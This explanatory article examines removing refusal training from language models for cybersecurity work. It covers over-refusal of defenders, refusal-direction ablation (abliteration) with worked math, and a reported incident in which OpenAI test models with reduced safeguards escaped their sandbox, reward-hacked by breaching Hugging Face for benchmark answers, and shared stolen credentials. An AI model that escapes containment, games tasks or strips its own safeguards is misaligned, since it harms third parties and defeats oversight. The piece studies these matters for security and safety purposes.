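# Removing safety training from language models for security work: mechanisms, evidence and alternatives

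## How language models learn to refuse, and what removal changes

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers. This includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline or redirect requests that look harmful. A response that openly declines is called a refusal, and one that avoids the request without openly declining is called a deflection. Because the model usually has no information beyond the wording of a request, it also refuses some legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask about the same flaws in nearly the same words. Some security users have turned to models whose refusals have been weakened or removed.

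What such a removal does to a model depends on what safety training put there in the first place.

### From text prediction to an assistant

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, then transforms the result. The list that comes out of a layer is the token's activation at that layer. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

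The weights are the stored numbers that determine how the layers calculate. Training changes them, but ordinary use does not. Activations exist only while the model runs and differ with every prompt.

Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token across a large body of text. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of one such process, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text. For the larger of the two model sizes, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days, and everything after that took about nine. Pretraining produces a base model, which may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because questions on web pages are followed by both.

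Instruction tuning closes that gap. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later developers built on. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for a demonstration set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing outputs, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant's weights so that its outputs earned higher scores from the reward model. Contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

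The assistant that Ouyang and colleagues trained was helpful, but it usually followed instructions even when harm could result. They had deliberately allowed this, and they call it perhaps the model's greatest limitation. When a prompt asked for maximal bias, the model produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Developers therefore have to train a model to refuse harmful requests as well as to follow instructions.

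### How examples and preferences produce refusal

The simplest way to teach a model to refuse is to include refusals in its fine-tuning examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees a prompt *x* and a target response *y*, and training lowers the loss −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), which is small when the model gives each token of the target a high probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) formulates safety fine-tuning as the same loss over two pooled datasets, one of ordinary tasks and one that pairs toxic prompts with safe refusals. The formula treats refusals like any other target response, so the model learns them in the same way.

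Models can learn to refuse from relatively few examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals, to 20,000 general instructions. A share of about 3% made the models substantially safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. With larger shares, the models began to reject harmless questions such as how to kill weeds. The proportion is similar at larger scale. Ettinger and colleagues list about 90,000 safety prompts among the 2.27 million in the supervised data for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, or just under 4%.

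Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each safety example into a stock refusal sentence and the reasons that follow it. They found that training on the stock sentence makes the model rely more on surface cues, so that a word like "shoot" triggers a refusal whether the object is a person or a photograph. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. Some over-refusal therefore comes from how developers write the examples, and they could fix it without removing safety training.

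The other way models learn to refuse is through preference feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report that Anthropic's earlier assistant became evasive because crowdworkers comparing two answers to a harmful prompt rewarded the evasive one, and the assistant was trained on those preferences. It often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable query it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. To train an assistant that would explain its refusals, they replaced the human labels for harm with a model's judgements based on a short list of written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers, trains on the revisions, and is then trained on a model's comparisons between answers.

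Many current training methods do not use a separate reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines one of them, direct preference optimisation, as training the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

Olmo 3's developers released a copy of the model after each training stage, so researchers can measure how refusals change from one stage to the next. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested each copy on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and used another model to judge whether the final answer gave real help. The base model gave such help on 39.0% of requests, and the conversational version did so on 3.0% after supervised training on examples. Preference optimisation then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning brought it down to 3.9%, so nearly all of the reduction in this model came from the supervised stage.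 The base model's figure needs some care because an answer that wanders off topic also counts as safe.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse, using plain examples, examples with written reasoning, and preferences. Both the training method and the model's architecture affected how it computed refusal. No method produced refusal that was spread over many components, preserved general capability and allowed small targeted corrections at the same time. An edit that works on one model may therefore not work the same way on another.

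A newer approach no longer makes the model choose between complying fully and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows OpenAI's o3 model fully answering a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics, then refusing a more suspiciously worded request for the same facts. For GPT-5, OpenAI judged the content of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The reward is *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* scores helpfulness and *s* scores safety, both from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer with *s* = 0 gets no reward, and a safe but curt refusal gets little because *h* is low. A general answer that leaves out the operational detail can score well on both. In a controlled comparison, this training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on plainly malicious prompts about the same.

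A model trained this way may hold back by giving vague answers, which researchers studying removal will miss if they only count refusals.

### Refusal is narrower than alignment

Alignment is the wider aim of making a model act as people intend. Ouyang and colleagues break it into being helpful, honest and harmless, and refusal is one behaviour that serves harmlessness. A model that no longer refuses may still admit that it does not know something, warn that a command will erase a disk, and keep to the format the user asked for, or it may have lost any of these behaviours. People often call such models "unaligned", but the word does not specify which behaviours remain.

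Some evidence from model activations suggests that refusal is separable from the recognition of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined activations in three open chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the first position, prompts clustered by whether they were harmful, and at the second, by whether the model refused them. Harmful requests that the model accepted still clustered with other harmful requests at the first position. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed this representation of harm, so the altered model complied with requests that it still represented as harmful.

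*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a compatible finding that a model's decision to refuse draws on a narrow signal of harm, while its judgements of right and wrong draw on a much broader set of features. The paper's causal test covers only one model. Neither finding shows that honesty or caution survives in behaviour, because a model can represent harm without acting on that representation.

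### Five places to intervene

Someone who wants fewer refusals can change the prompt, a runtime filter, or the model's activations, weights or training. Their options depend on their access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model and alter it, but customers can use a model behind an API only by sending text to the provider's servers.

| Place | What changes | Open-weight model | Model behind an API |
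|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model reads | Anyone who runs it | The customer, within the provider's rules |
| Runtime filter | A separate system around the model | Whoever runs the model decides whether to have one | The provider |
| Activations during use | The running calculation; the stored model stays as it was | Anyone who runs it with suitable software | The provider |
| Weights | The stored model | Anyone with enough computing power | The provider, or customers where it sells fine-tuning |
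| Fresh training without safety data | A new assistant grown from the base model | Anyone with the means, if the developer released the base model | The provider |

A prompt stating that the user has permission to test a system changes only the model's input. *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026), a study of removal for security work, therefore uses this kind of prompt as a baseline for comparison with removal.

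Users see a blocked request whether it comes from trained refusal or a runtime filter, but a filter inspects the model's inputs or outputs without changing its computation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a pair of filters, one on inputs and one on outputs, raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 sampled conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) is somewhat less separate from the model, because its first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations. Its second stage is a heavier ensemble. Either safeguard can still be removed without the other, trained refusals by editing the weights and outside filters by switching them off. A downloaded open-weight model has only the filters its new operator installs.

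Software can change a model's activations while the model runs. It intercepts the list of numbers passed between two layers and alters it, for instance by removing the component along a refusal direction, along which refused and answered requests differ on average. Turning the software off restores the original model. Isaac and Gervais prefer such reversible changes for high-risk audits, because a laboratory can test a model's skill without creating an altered copy that might leak.

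Changes to a model's weights persist and are included in every copy of the file. Abliteration usually means editing the weights to remove a refusal direction. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that requires less computation because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, for example, contains nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA represents the change to it as the product of two thin matrices. If each is 8 numbers wide, together they contain about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the original. LoRA can be used to remove refusals or to add them, as Bianchi and colleagues did.

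Fresh training leaves out safety data from the start, so no safety training has to be removed later. Bai and colleagues trained "helpful" assistants on feedback about helpfulness only, as a starting point for their safer ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) notes that the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 were trained by applying reinforcement learning to the base model, with no supervised examples. Latif and colleagues measured unsafe rates for these versions from 10.3%, for the one trained on precise instruction-following, to 55.7%, for the one trained on a general mix. The versions differ in both data and objective, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but skipping the usual safety examples clearly does not determine how a model will behave.

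Whether a model is released openly or through an API affects who can correct a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues point out that an API lets the provider restrict uses, watch for misuse and cut people off, but it also reduces transparency and gives the provider more power. The provider can't apply any of those controls to a model that someone has already downloaded.

### Four quantities, and why refusals alone mislead

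Isaac and Gervais score each altered model on three sets of prompts: authorised security tasks, harmless general tasks, and harmful requests outside the authorised work.

- Refusal is the share of authorised tasks that the model declines.
- Task success is how well it does those tasks, by a test or a marking scheme.
- Capability retention is how much of the original model's skill survives on ordinary tasks.
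- Spillover is the increase in compliance with harmful requests outside the intended use.

They also record attempts, since a model can stop refusing and still produce nothing of use.

These can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a hospital's security team tests a model before and after someone reduces its refusals, using 100 prompts of each kind.

| Out of 100 prompts | Original | Altered |
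|---|---|---|
| Authorised repairs refused | 40 | 2 |
| Authorised repairs done correctly | 45 | 46 |
| General questions answered correctly | 80 | 71 |
| Harmful outside requests fulfilled | 4 | 55 |

The altered model gives the hospital 38 more attempts but only one more working repair. Perhaps the original never had the skill for the tasks it refused, or perhaps the alteration lost about as many working repairs as it gained; only a task-by-task comparison would show which. The model's general skill has also dropped, and it now helps with more than half of the requests that nobody wanted it to fulfill. The seller could still truthfully advertise 95% fewer refusals, and the team would have judged the alteration a success if it had counted only refusals.

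KL divergence takes little compute and supplements the retention score by measuring how far the altered model's predictions have moved from the original's. At each step, both models assign a probability to every possible next token. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighting each token by the probability that one of the models, usually the original, gives it. The result is zero if the models agree everywhere and grows as their predictions diverge. Developers also use it during training, as a penalty that keeps a model near its starting point. A small value on harmless prompts means that everyday behaviour has changed little, but it gives no information about harmful prompts left out of the test. A large value does not show whether the change was for better or worse.

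Even the refusal count can be inaccurate. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) labels a response a refusal if it opens with one of a few set phrases, such as an apology, and Zhao and colleagues search for common refusal wording. These methods are quick and repeatable, but they count a deflection as an answer if it doesn't use the expected wording.

Spillover also depends on how someone runs the model. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning off and on, without changing the weights. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8%. If this setting also changed between tests run before and after safety training was removed, its effect would be mistaken for an effect of the removal.

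## Defenders whose requests were refused: a competition and a breach

Two cases show how over-refusal affects security teams, who have to study attacks to stop them. In one, researchers counted refusals at a student competition. In the other, the company Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to investigate a break-in, and the providers' safeguards blocked much of the work. Both cases seem to support removing safety training, although neither group is known to have used a model altered that way.

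### Refusals at a student competition

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of US students defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI analysed 2,390 conversations from the competition, each with one prompt and one response. The study covered three models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B.

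The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. These figures include open refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and generic guidance without usable detail. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary by the paper's first author (Campbell, 2026), wrongly describes the whole 12.2% as outright refusals.

Campbell and colleagues found refusals by searching responses for set phrases. To check this method, three of them labelled 200 responses by hand. The search flagged 50% as refusals and the human majority only 35%, so the researchers call their rates upper bounds. They may not be, because the search also missed some refusals. The search and the humans agreed on 80% of the responses, which means that the humans confirmed about 65 of the 100 flagged responses and found about 5 refusals among the other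 100. In the full dataset, the search flagged only 12.2% of responses, so missed refusals count for more. If the same error rates held there, the two kinds of error would roughly cancel out.

Refusal rates also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (configuring a computer to be harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and none for log analysis. Hardening's top position is odd, since it requires less talk of attacks than malware analysis does. The researchers sorted prompts into tasks by keyword, and a classifier given only the task could barely predict refusals. This suggests that few prompts fall into the tasks with high rates, so the exact percentages may not be very stable.

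The study did not establish how these refusals affected the students. Its methods include comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper reports no result for this comparison. A student who received a refusal may have lost the system or just asked again.

### Why keywords predict so little

Campbell and colleagues listed 11 words associated with attacks, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained a listed word and 11.2% of those that did not. The researchers only sorted the students' existing prompts by vocabulary, so some of the gap may come from differences in what the students wanted, although the paper describes the two groups as equivalent in meaning.

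The published rates also make it possible to estimate how many prompts each comparison rests on.

| Feature of the prompt | Refused with it | Refused without it | Estimated prompts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack word | 30.5% | 11.2% | 120 |
| Claim of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% | 130 |
| Claim of authorisation, among prompts with an attack word | 50.0% | 28.7% | 10 |

Only about 5% of the prompts contained a listed attack word, and those prompts account for about 36 of the 291 refusals. Nearly nine in ten refusals were of prompts with no listed word.

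This helps explain a result that at first seems to contradict the first row of the table. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained an attack word or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. Another classifier used prompt embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole text and are similar for texts with similar content. It scored 0.827.

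An attack word helps to rank two prompts only when one of them contains such a word and the other doesn't. About 12% of refused prompts and 4% of answered prompts contain one. For a single yes-or-no feature like this,

AUC = 0.5 + (share among refused − share among answered) / 2 = 0.5 + (0.12 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.54.

An attack word can nearly triple the chance that a prompt is refused, but such words are so rare that they predict very few refusals overall. Claims of authorisation are about as rare and add only a little. Embeddings predict refusals better because they carry information about every prompt. A question about how a piece of malware survives a restart has an embedding close to that of a request to write such malware, even if neither contains a listed word.

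Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful content. As further evidence, they found the ten prompts whose embeddings were most similar to that of each prompt. The models had refused 32.7% of these neighbours for refused prompts, compared with 12.3% for answered prompts.

The prediction result is solid, but the explanation is less certain, and the researchers leave open what the boundary between refused and answered prompts represents. Embeddings also reflect topic and phrasing, and a classifier can use any of these without showing which one the model relied on. Even a refused prompt's nearest neighbours were mostly answered. Surface cues probably play some part, since Kim and Kim found that training on stock refusal sentences makes models react to single words.

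### Claims that a model cannot check

Some students told the model that they were on the defending team or taking part in a competition. The models refused these prompts more often than the rest (21.8% versus 11.6%). Among prompts that also contained an attack word, the refusal rate was 50%, although that figure comes from only about ten prompts.

Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something risky. To separate the effect of the claim from that of the task, the researchers had prompts rewritten without the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one example, a student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train "our cyber athletes" for a competition try-out. Llama refused, but it answered a version that called the event a "challenge" and gave the purpose as improving skills.

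This evidence is weaker than it looks. The drop amounts to about ten prompts. Campbell and colleagues describe rewording prompts that a model had refused, and if they left the answered ones alone, the refusal rate could only go down. Models often respond differently when given the same prompt twice, so some of these requests might have succeeded unchanged. A fair test would also resubmit the original wording, but the paper reports no such control.

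There is also a good reason for models to give these claims little weight: anyone can type them. How much a claim should matter depends on who tends to make it:

odds of an attacker, given the claim = odds of an attacker beforehand × P(claim | attacker) / P(claim | defender).

In the competition, between 5% and 6% of the defenders' prompts contained a claim. If attackers included one in 10% of theirs, a claim would nearly double the odds that the user is an attacker, and a model would be right to become more cautious. The figure for attackers is unknown, but Campbell and colleagues note that attackers often pose as security researchers, and suggest that models may have learned to treat such language as a trick.

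The students were telling the truth, and they were entitled to help even though attackers lie. But a prompt is a poor way to establish who someone is. Campbell proposes that the system around the model should signal authorisation, instead of the user stating it in the prompt. For example, a provider could check a customer's identity once and attach the permission to the account.

Another approach puts less weight on intent. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which may be routine testing or the first step of a breach. The framework rates a request on how much it would contribute to an attack, how much damage could follow, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users make it, and how technically complex it is. A defender would not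 have to prove anything under such a policy, but an attacker who sent the same request would get the same help.

All three models in the competition study date from 2024. Developers have since changed their methods, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, so the study's percentages should not be applied to the models of 2026. The Hugging Face case provides evidence about newer models, but no refusal rate.

### The breach at Hugging Face

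Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems earlier that month. The agent used a malicious dataset to run code on the servers, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its security alerts.

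Investigators then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. They first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the requests contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on the company's own infrastructure. Hugging Face reports that model-driven analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it referenced, inside the company.

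The company published a longer technical timeline on July 27. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary, which counts about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. The agent had encrypted many of its payloads, and the investigators deciphered most of them using open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that the team found after working out the encryption. Without that work, the company might not have known which other credentials to replace.

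The later report also identified the models that had not helped. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, names them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and quotes the company's statement that they "refused a large part of that work". That wording suggests some requests may have succeeded, whereas the first disclosure simply said that the attempt had not worked. Nobody has published the individual requests, so it is hard to tell how many succeeded or whether rewording would have helped.

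It is also unclear whether the models' own training or a runtime filter stopped the work, because "guardrails" can mean either. If it was a filter, the case provides little evidence about trained refusals, which are the only kind that editing a model's weights can remove.

### The attacking models had reduced refusals

When Hugging Face made its first disclosure, it did not know which model had powered the attack. It suggested either a jailbroken hosted model, one a user had tricked past its safeguards, or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

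OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of tasks that require exploiting software flaws. It had also switched off the runtime filters it uses for customers so that it could measure the models' maximum ability, because a model that refuses a task may look less capable than it is. The models escaped from their isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to get them.

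OpenAI's later technical report attributes most of the activity to the unreleased research model. It says GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and ran "without classifiers and with reduced safeguards" (classifiers are the runtime filters). The attack therefore involved models with reduced refusals, but OpenAI had arranged this for a test. There is no indication that an outsider had removed their safety training.

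It is less clear whether the reduced refusals caused the break-in. A model with its full safeguards might have declined the exploit tasks at the start, and OpenAI says its production filters would have flagged them. But a willingness to attack a test system does not by itself lead a model to attack another company. OpenAI blames the models' tendency to cheat for rewards, which training had reinforced, along with their persistence and tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, where they shared stolen credentials and other finds.

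In a preliminary experiment after the incident, OpenAI ran models on ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex. The models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI is describing its own failure, so independent confirmation would be useful. The experiment did not test the effect of restoring the models' refusals, but it suggests that a model can stay within its assigned limits for reasons other than refusal training.

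### Who bears the cost of refusals

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers. Attackers can choose a model with few safeguards, fine-tune the refusals away, or trick a hosted model into complying. Defenders usually work for organisations that require approved tools, so they have to put up with the refusals. They are harmed most during an attack, when there is little time to rephrase a question. The harm could grow as defenders hand work to autonomous agents, because an agent may skip a refused step and report that the job is done, where a person could try different wording.

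The breach partly supports this argument, because it shows that attackers and defenders can face very different restrictions. Hugging Face observed that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while safeguards were blocking the company's own investigation. Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, similarly notes that safeguards were absent from the benchmark run but applied to the defenders who had to clean up after it. But the argument is about criminals who seek out unrestricted models, and in this case OpenAI had loosened the safeguards on its own models. The breach therefore does not show how easily an ordinary criminal could obtain a model as capable as OpenAI's.

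The competition study can't settle the matter either, because it includes no attackers. To compare the burdens on defenders and attackers, researchers would need to know how often safeguards stop malicious users and how much time the rest lose getting around them. A safeguard that delays a defender for ten minutes may still be worthwhile if it stops many less skilled attackers.

How much refusals affect attackers and defenders depends on how far the best hosted models are ahead of the models that anyone can download. If the gap is small, attackers lose little by avoiding hosted models, and prepared defenders can avoid them too. If it is large, refusals deny both sides valuable capabilities, and exempting verified defenders would help more. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which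 would suggest a small gap in this case. Even then, defenders face obstacles that criminals don't, such as company rules on which software they may use and the risk of losing an account.

Some people drew broader conclusions from the breach. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told followers that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business is built around open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before. In its own disclosure, however, Hugging Face wrote that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

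### Whether defenders need altered models

These cases alone do not show that defenders need models with their safety training removed. Hugging Face never says that it modified GLM-5.2's refusals. According to noze, the team used a quantised version, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to reduce memory use and running costs, but noze mentions no change to its refusals. As far as the published evidence shows, an open-weight model with its original safety training did the work that the hosted models had refused.

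The competition results support the same conclusion. Llama, the only open-weight model of the three, refused 6.6% of requests without any alteration, about a third of Claude's rate. A team that switched from Claude to Llama might have avoided most of its refusals without removing Llama's safety training. Removing it could then have helped only with the remaining 6.6%, and the study doesn't show whether Llama was capable of completing those tasks. The study also doesn't show whether Llama's answers were as good as Claude's, so the team might have received worse answers after switching.

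Hugging Face concluded that other defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident. This avoids providers' filters and account suspensions, and it avoids sending stolen credentials to other companies. Editing the model's weights would not add any of these benefits. But self-hosting a large model requires suitable hardware and people who know how to run it, which many smaller organisations lack.

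Verified access would suit some of those organisations better. Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that the problem was the lack of a verified way for legitimate incident responders to get past leading providers' guardrails, rather than the guardrails themselves. Her claim that no leading provider offered this was too sweeping, as OpenAI announced on July 21 that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. But Hugging Face joined after the attack, and a team in the middle of an emergency can't count on a provider to approve it in time. Verified access also means sending sensitive data to the provider, which some teams are not allowed to do.

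The need for an altered model would be clearer if a team had to keep its data in-house, its local model still refused essential work after the team carefully reworded its requests, and the team had evidence that the altered model could do that work. Neither the competition nor the breach provides such an example.

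## The 2024 experiment that found a refusal direction

The usual way to edit refusals out of an open-weight model comes from basic research into how refusal works. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models and found one direction in each model's activations that controlled refusal. Removing the direction made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They previewed the result in an April 2024 forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and presented the full paper later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

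### From circuits to a bottleneck

The researchers first looked for a "refusal circuit", meaning the neurons and attention heads that produce a refusal. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.) They found the rough outline of one but learned little from it. The forum post suggests that refusal may not have a circuit of its own, because fine-tuning seems to adjust mechanisms the model already has.

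They then looked for a feature, a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a property of the text. Requests about bombs, fraud and malware share little vocabulary, yet a model refuses all of them in much the same way. The researchers guessed that all such requests produce a single intermediate feature, and that the model refuses whenever this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should prevent refusal and inserting it should cause refusal.

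Other groups had already done parts of this work. According to the forum post, Zou and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness in 2023, and adding it raised one model's refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from multiple-choice answers, but steering with it did not get past refusals when the model wrote freely. Arditi and colleagues added a simple intervention that did get past them and showed that it worked across many models.

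### The difference between two averages

To find a candidate direction, the researchers ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the activations. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

*d* = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests.

Dividing *d* by its length gives a unit vector *r*, which has length 1 and the same direction as *d*. Suppose a model's activations had just two numbers, averaging (2.0, 2.5) on harmful requests and (0.8, 0.9) on harmless ones. Then the difference *d* is (1.2, 1.6). Its length is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2, so *r* = (0.6, 0.8). Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

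Averaging cancels out most of the details that distinguish one request from another, such as a bank mentioned in one harmful request or a chemical in another. Subtracting one set's average from the other's leaves whatever differs consistently between the two sets. This could be a signal that leads the model to refuse, a representation of harm, or an accidental difference in style or subject, and the subtraction can't separate these.

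The calculation also produces a different candidate at each layer, so the researchers picked the one that best suppressed refusal on a separate set of harmful requests. They then tested it on requests they had not used for the choice. For the forum post, they ignored how well a candidate could cause refusal. The chosen direction caused it anyway, which is better evidence for a common bottleneck than if they had selected the direction for both effects. For the paper, they added checks that the direction could cause refusal and that removing it changed the model's predictions on harmless requests very little.

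### Removing the direction from an activation

Ablation is the general term for removing part of a system to find out what it contributes. Here the part is the component of an activation *h* that lies along *r*:

*h′* = *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r*.

The dot product *h*·*r* multiplies the matching entries of *h* and *r* and adds the results. Since *r* has length 1, the dot product measures how far *h* extends in the direction of *r*. Multiplying *r* by this number gives the part of *h* that lies along *r*, which is then subtracted from *h*.

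Take *h* = (2, 1) and *r* = (0.6, 0.8):

- *h*·*r* = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.
- (*h*·*r*)*r* = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).
- *h′* = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).

The new activation has no component along *r*, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Both entries changed, although the operation removed only one direction. A direction can combine small contributions from every entry, so no single neuron has to be responsible for refusal. The part of *h* at right angles to *r* is unchanged. That part has only one dimension in this example, but it has 4,095 in an activation with 4,096 numbers.

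The researchers applied the projection throughout the model and at every token, because later layers could otherwise put the component back.

### What happened when the direction was gone

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some developers trained refusal mainly through supervised examples and others also used preference feedback, so the result does not depend on a single training method.

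For the main test, the researchers used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that covers ten categories, including malware and hacking, fraud, physical harm and privacy. They gave each response a refusal score, based on whether it contained a common refusal phrase, and a safety score, based on whether a separate model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, judged that it contained harmful content.

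Both scores fell in all the models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the changes were:

| Score on harmful requests | Original | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a refusal phrase | 95% | 1% |
| Responses judged safe | 97% | 15% |

At least 14 of the 100 responses contained no refusal phrase, yet Llama Guard found nothing harmful in them. Some of these may have been deflections, and others may have been vague or off topic. Llama Guard classified 85 responses as harmful but did not check whether their content was correct or would work. The test therefore establishes that the model stopped refusing, but it gives much weaker evidence of how useful the model became to an attacker or a defender.

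The same projection becomes permanent if an open-weight model's weights are edited so that no part of the model writes along the direction. Abliteration originated from this edit.

Arditi and colleagues tested permanently edited models on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, and found that the results could depend heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The edited 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 79.9% of requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the figures were 74.8% without and 79.2% with. Llama 2's default prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful answers, whereas Qwen's only describes a helpful assistant. A likely explanation is that the edited Llama could still follow an instruction to be careful, even though it no longer refused most harmful requests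 without one. If so, an organisation could use the system prompt to set its own limits on an edited model, but anyone who controls the prompt could delete them.

### Making a model refuse harmless requests

For the opposite test, the researchers measured how strongly the direction appears on average in harmful requests. If *m* is that average component, the forum post gives the intervention on a harmless request as

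*h′* = *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r* + *m r*.

The first part removes the activation's existing component along *r*, and the last part adds the amount typical of a harmful request. In the two-number example, *m* = 2.0 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 3.2. The average harmless activation, (0.8, 0.9), has a component of 1.2 along *r*. Removing that leaves (0.08, −0.06), and adding 3.2*r* gives (2.0, 2.5), which is the average harmful activation.

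The researchers made this change at only one layer and tested it on 128 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks, which the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning, saying the list would be "unethical and potentially harmful". When asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that games could be addictive and did not belong in teaching.

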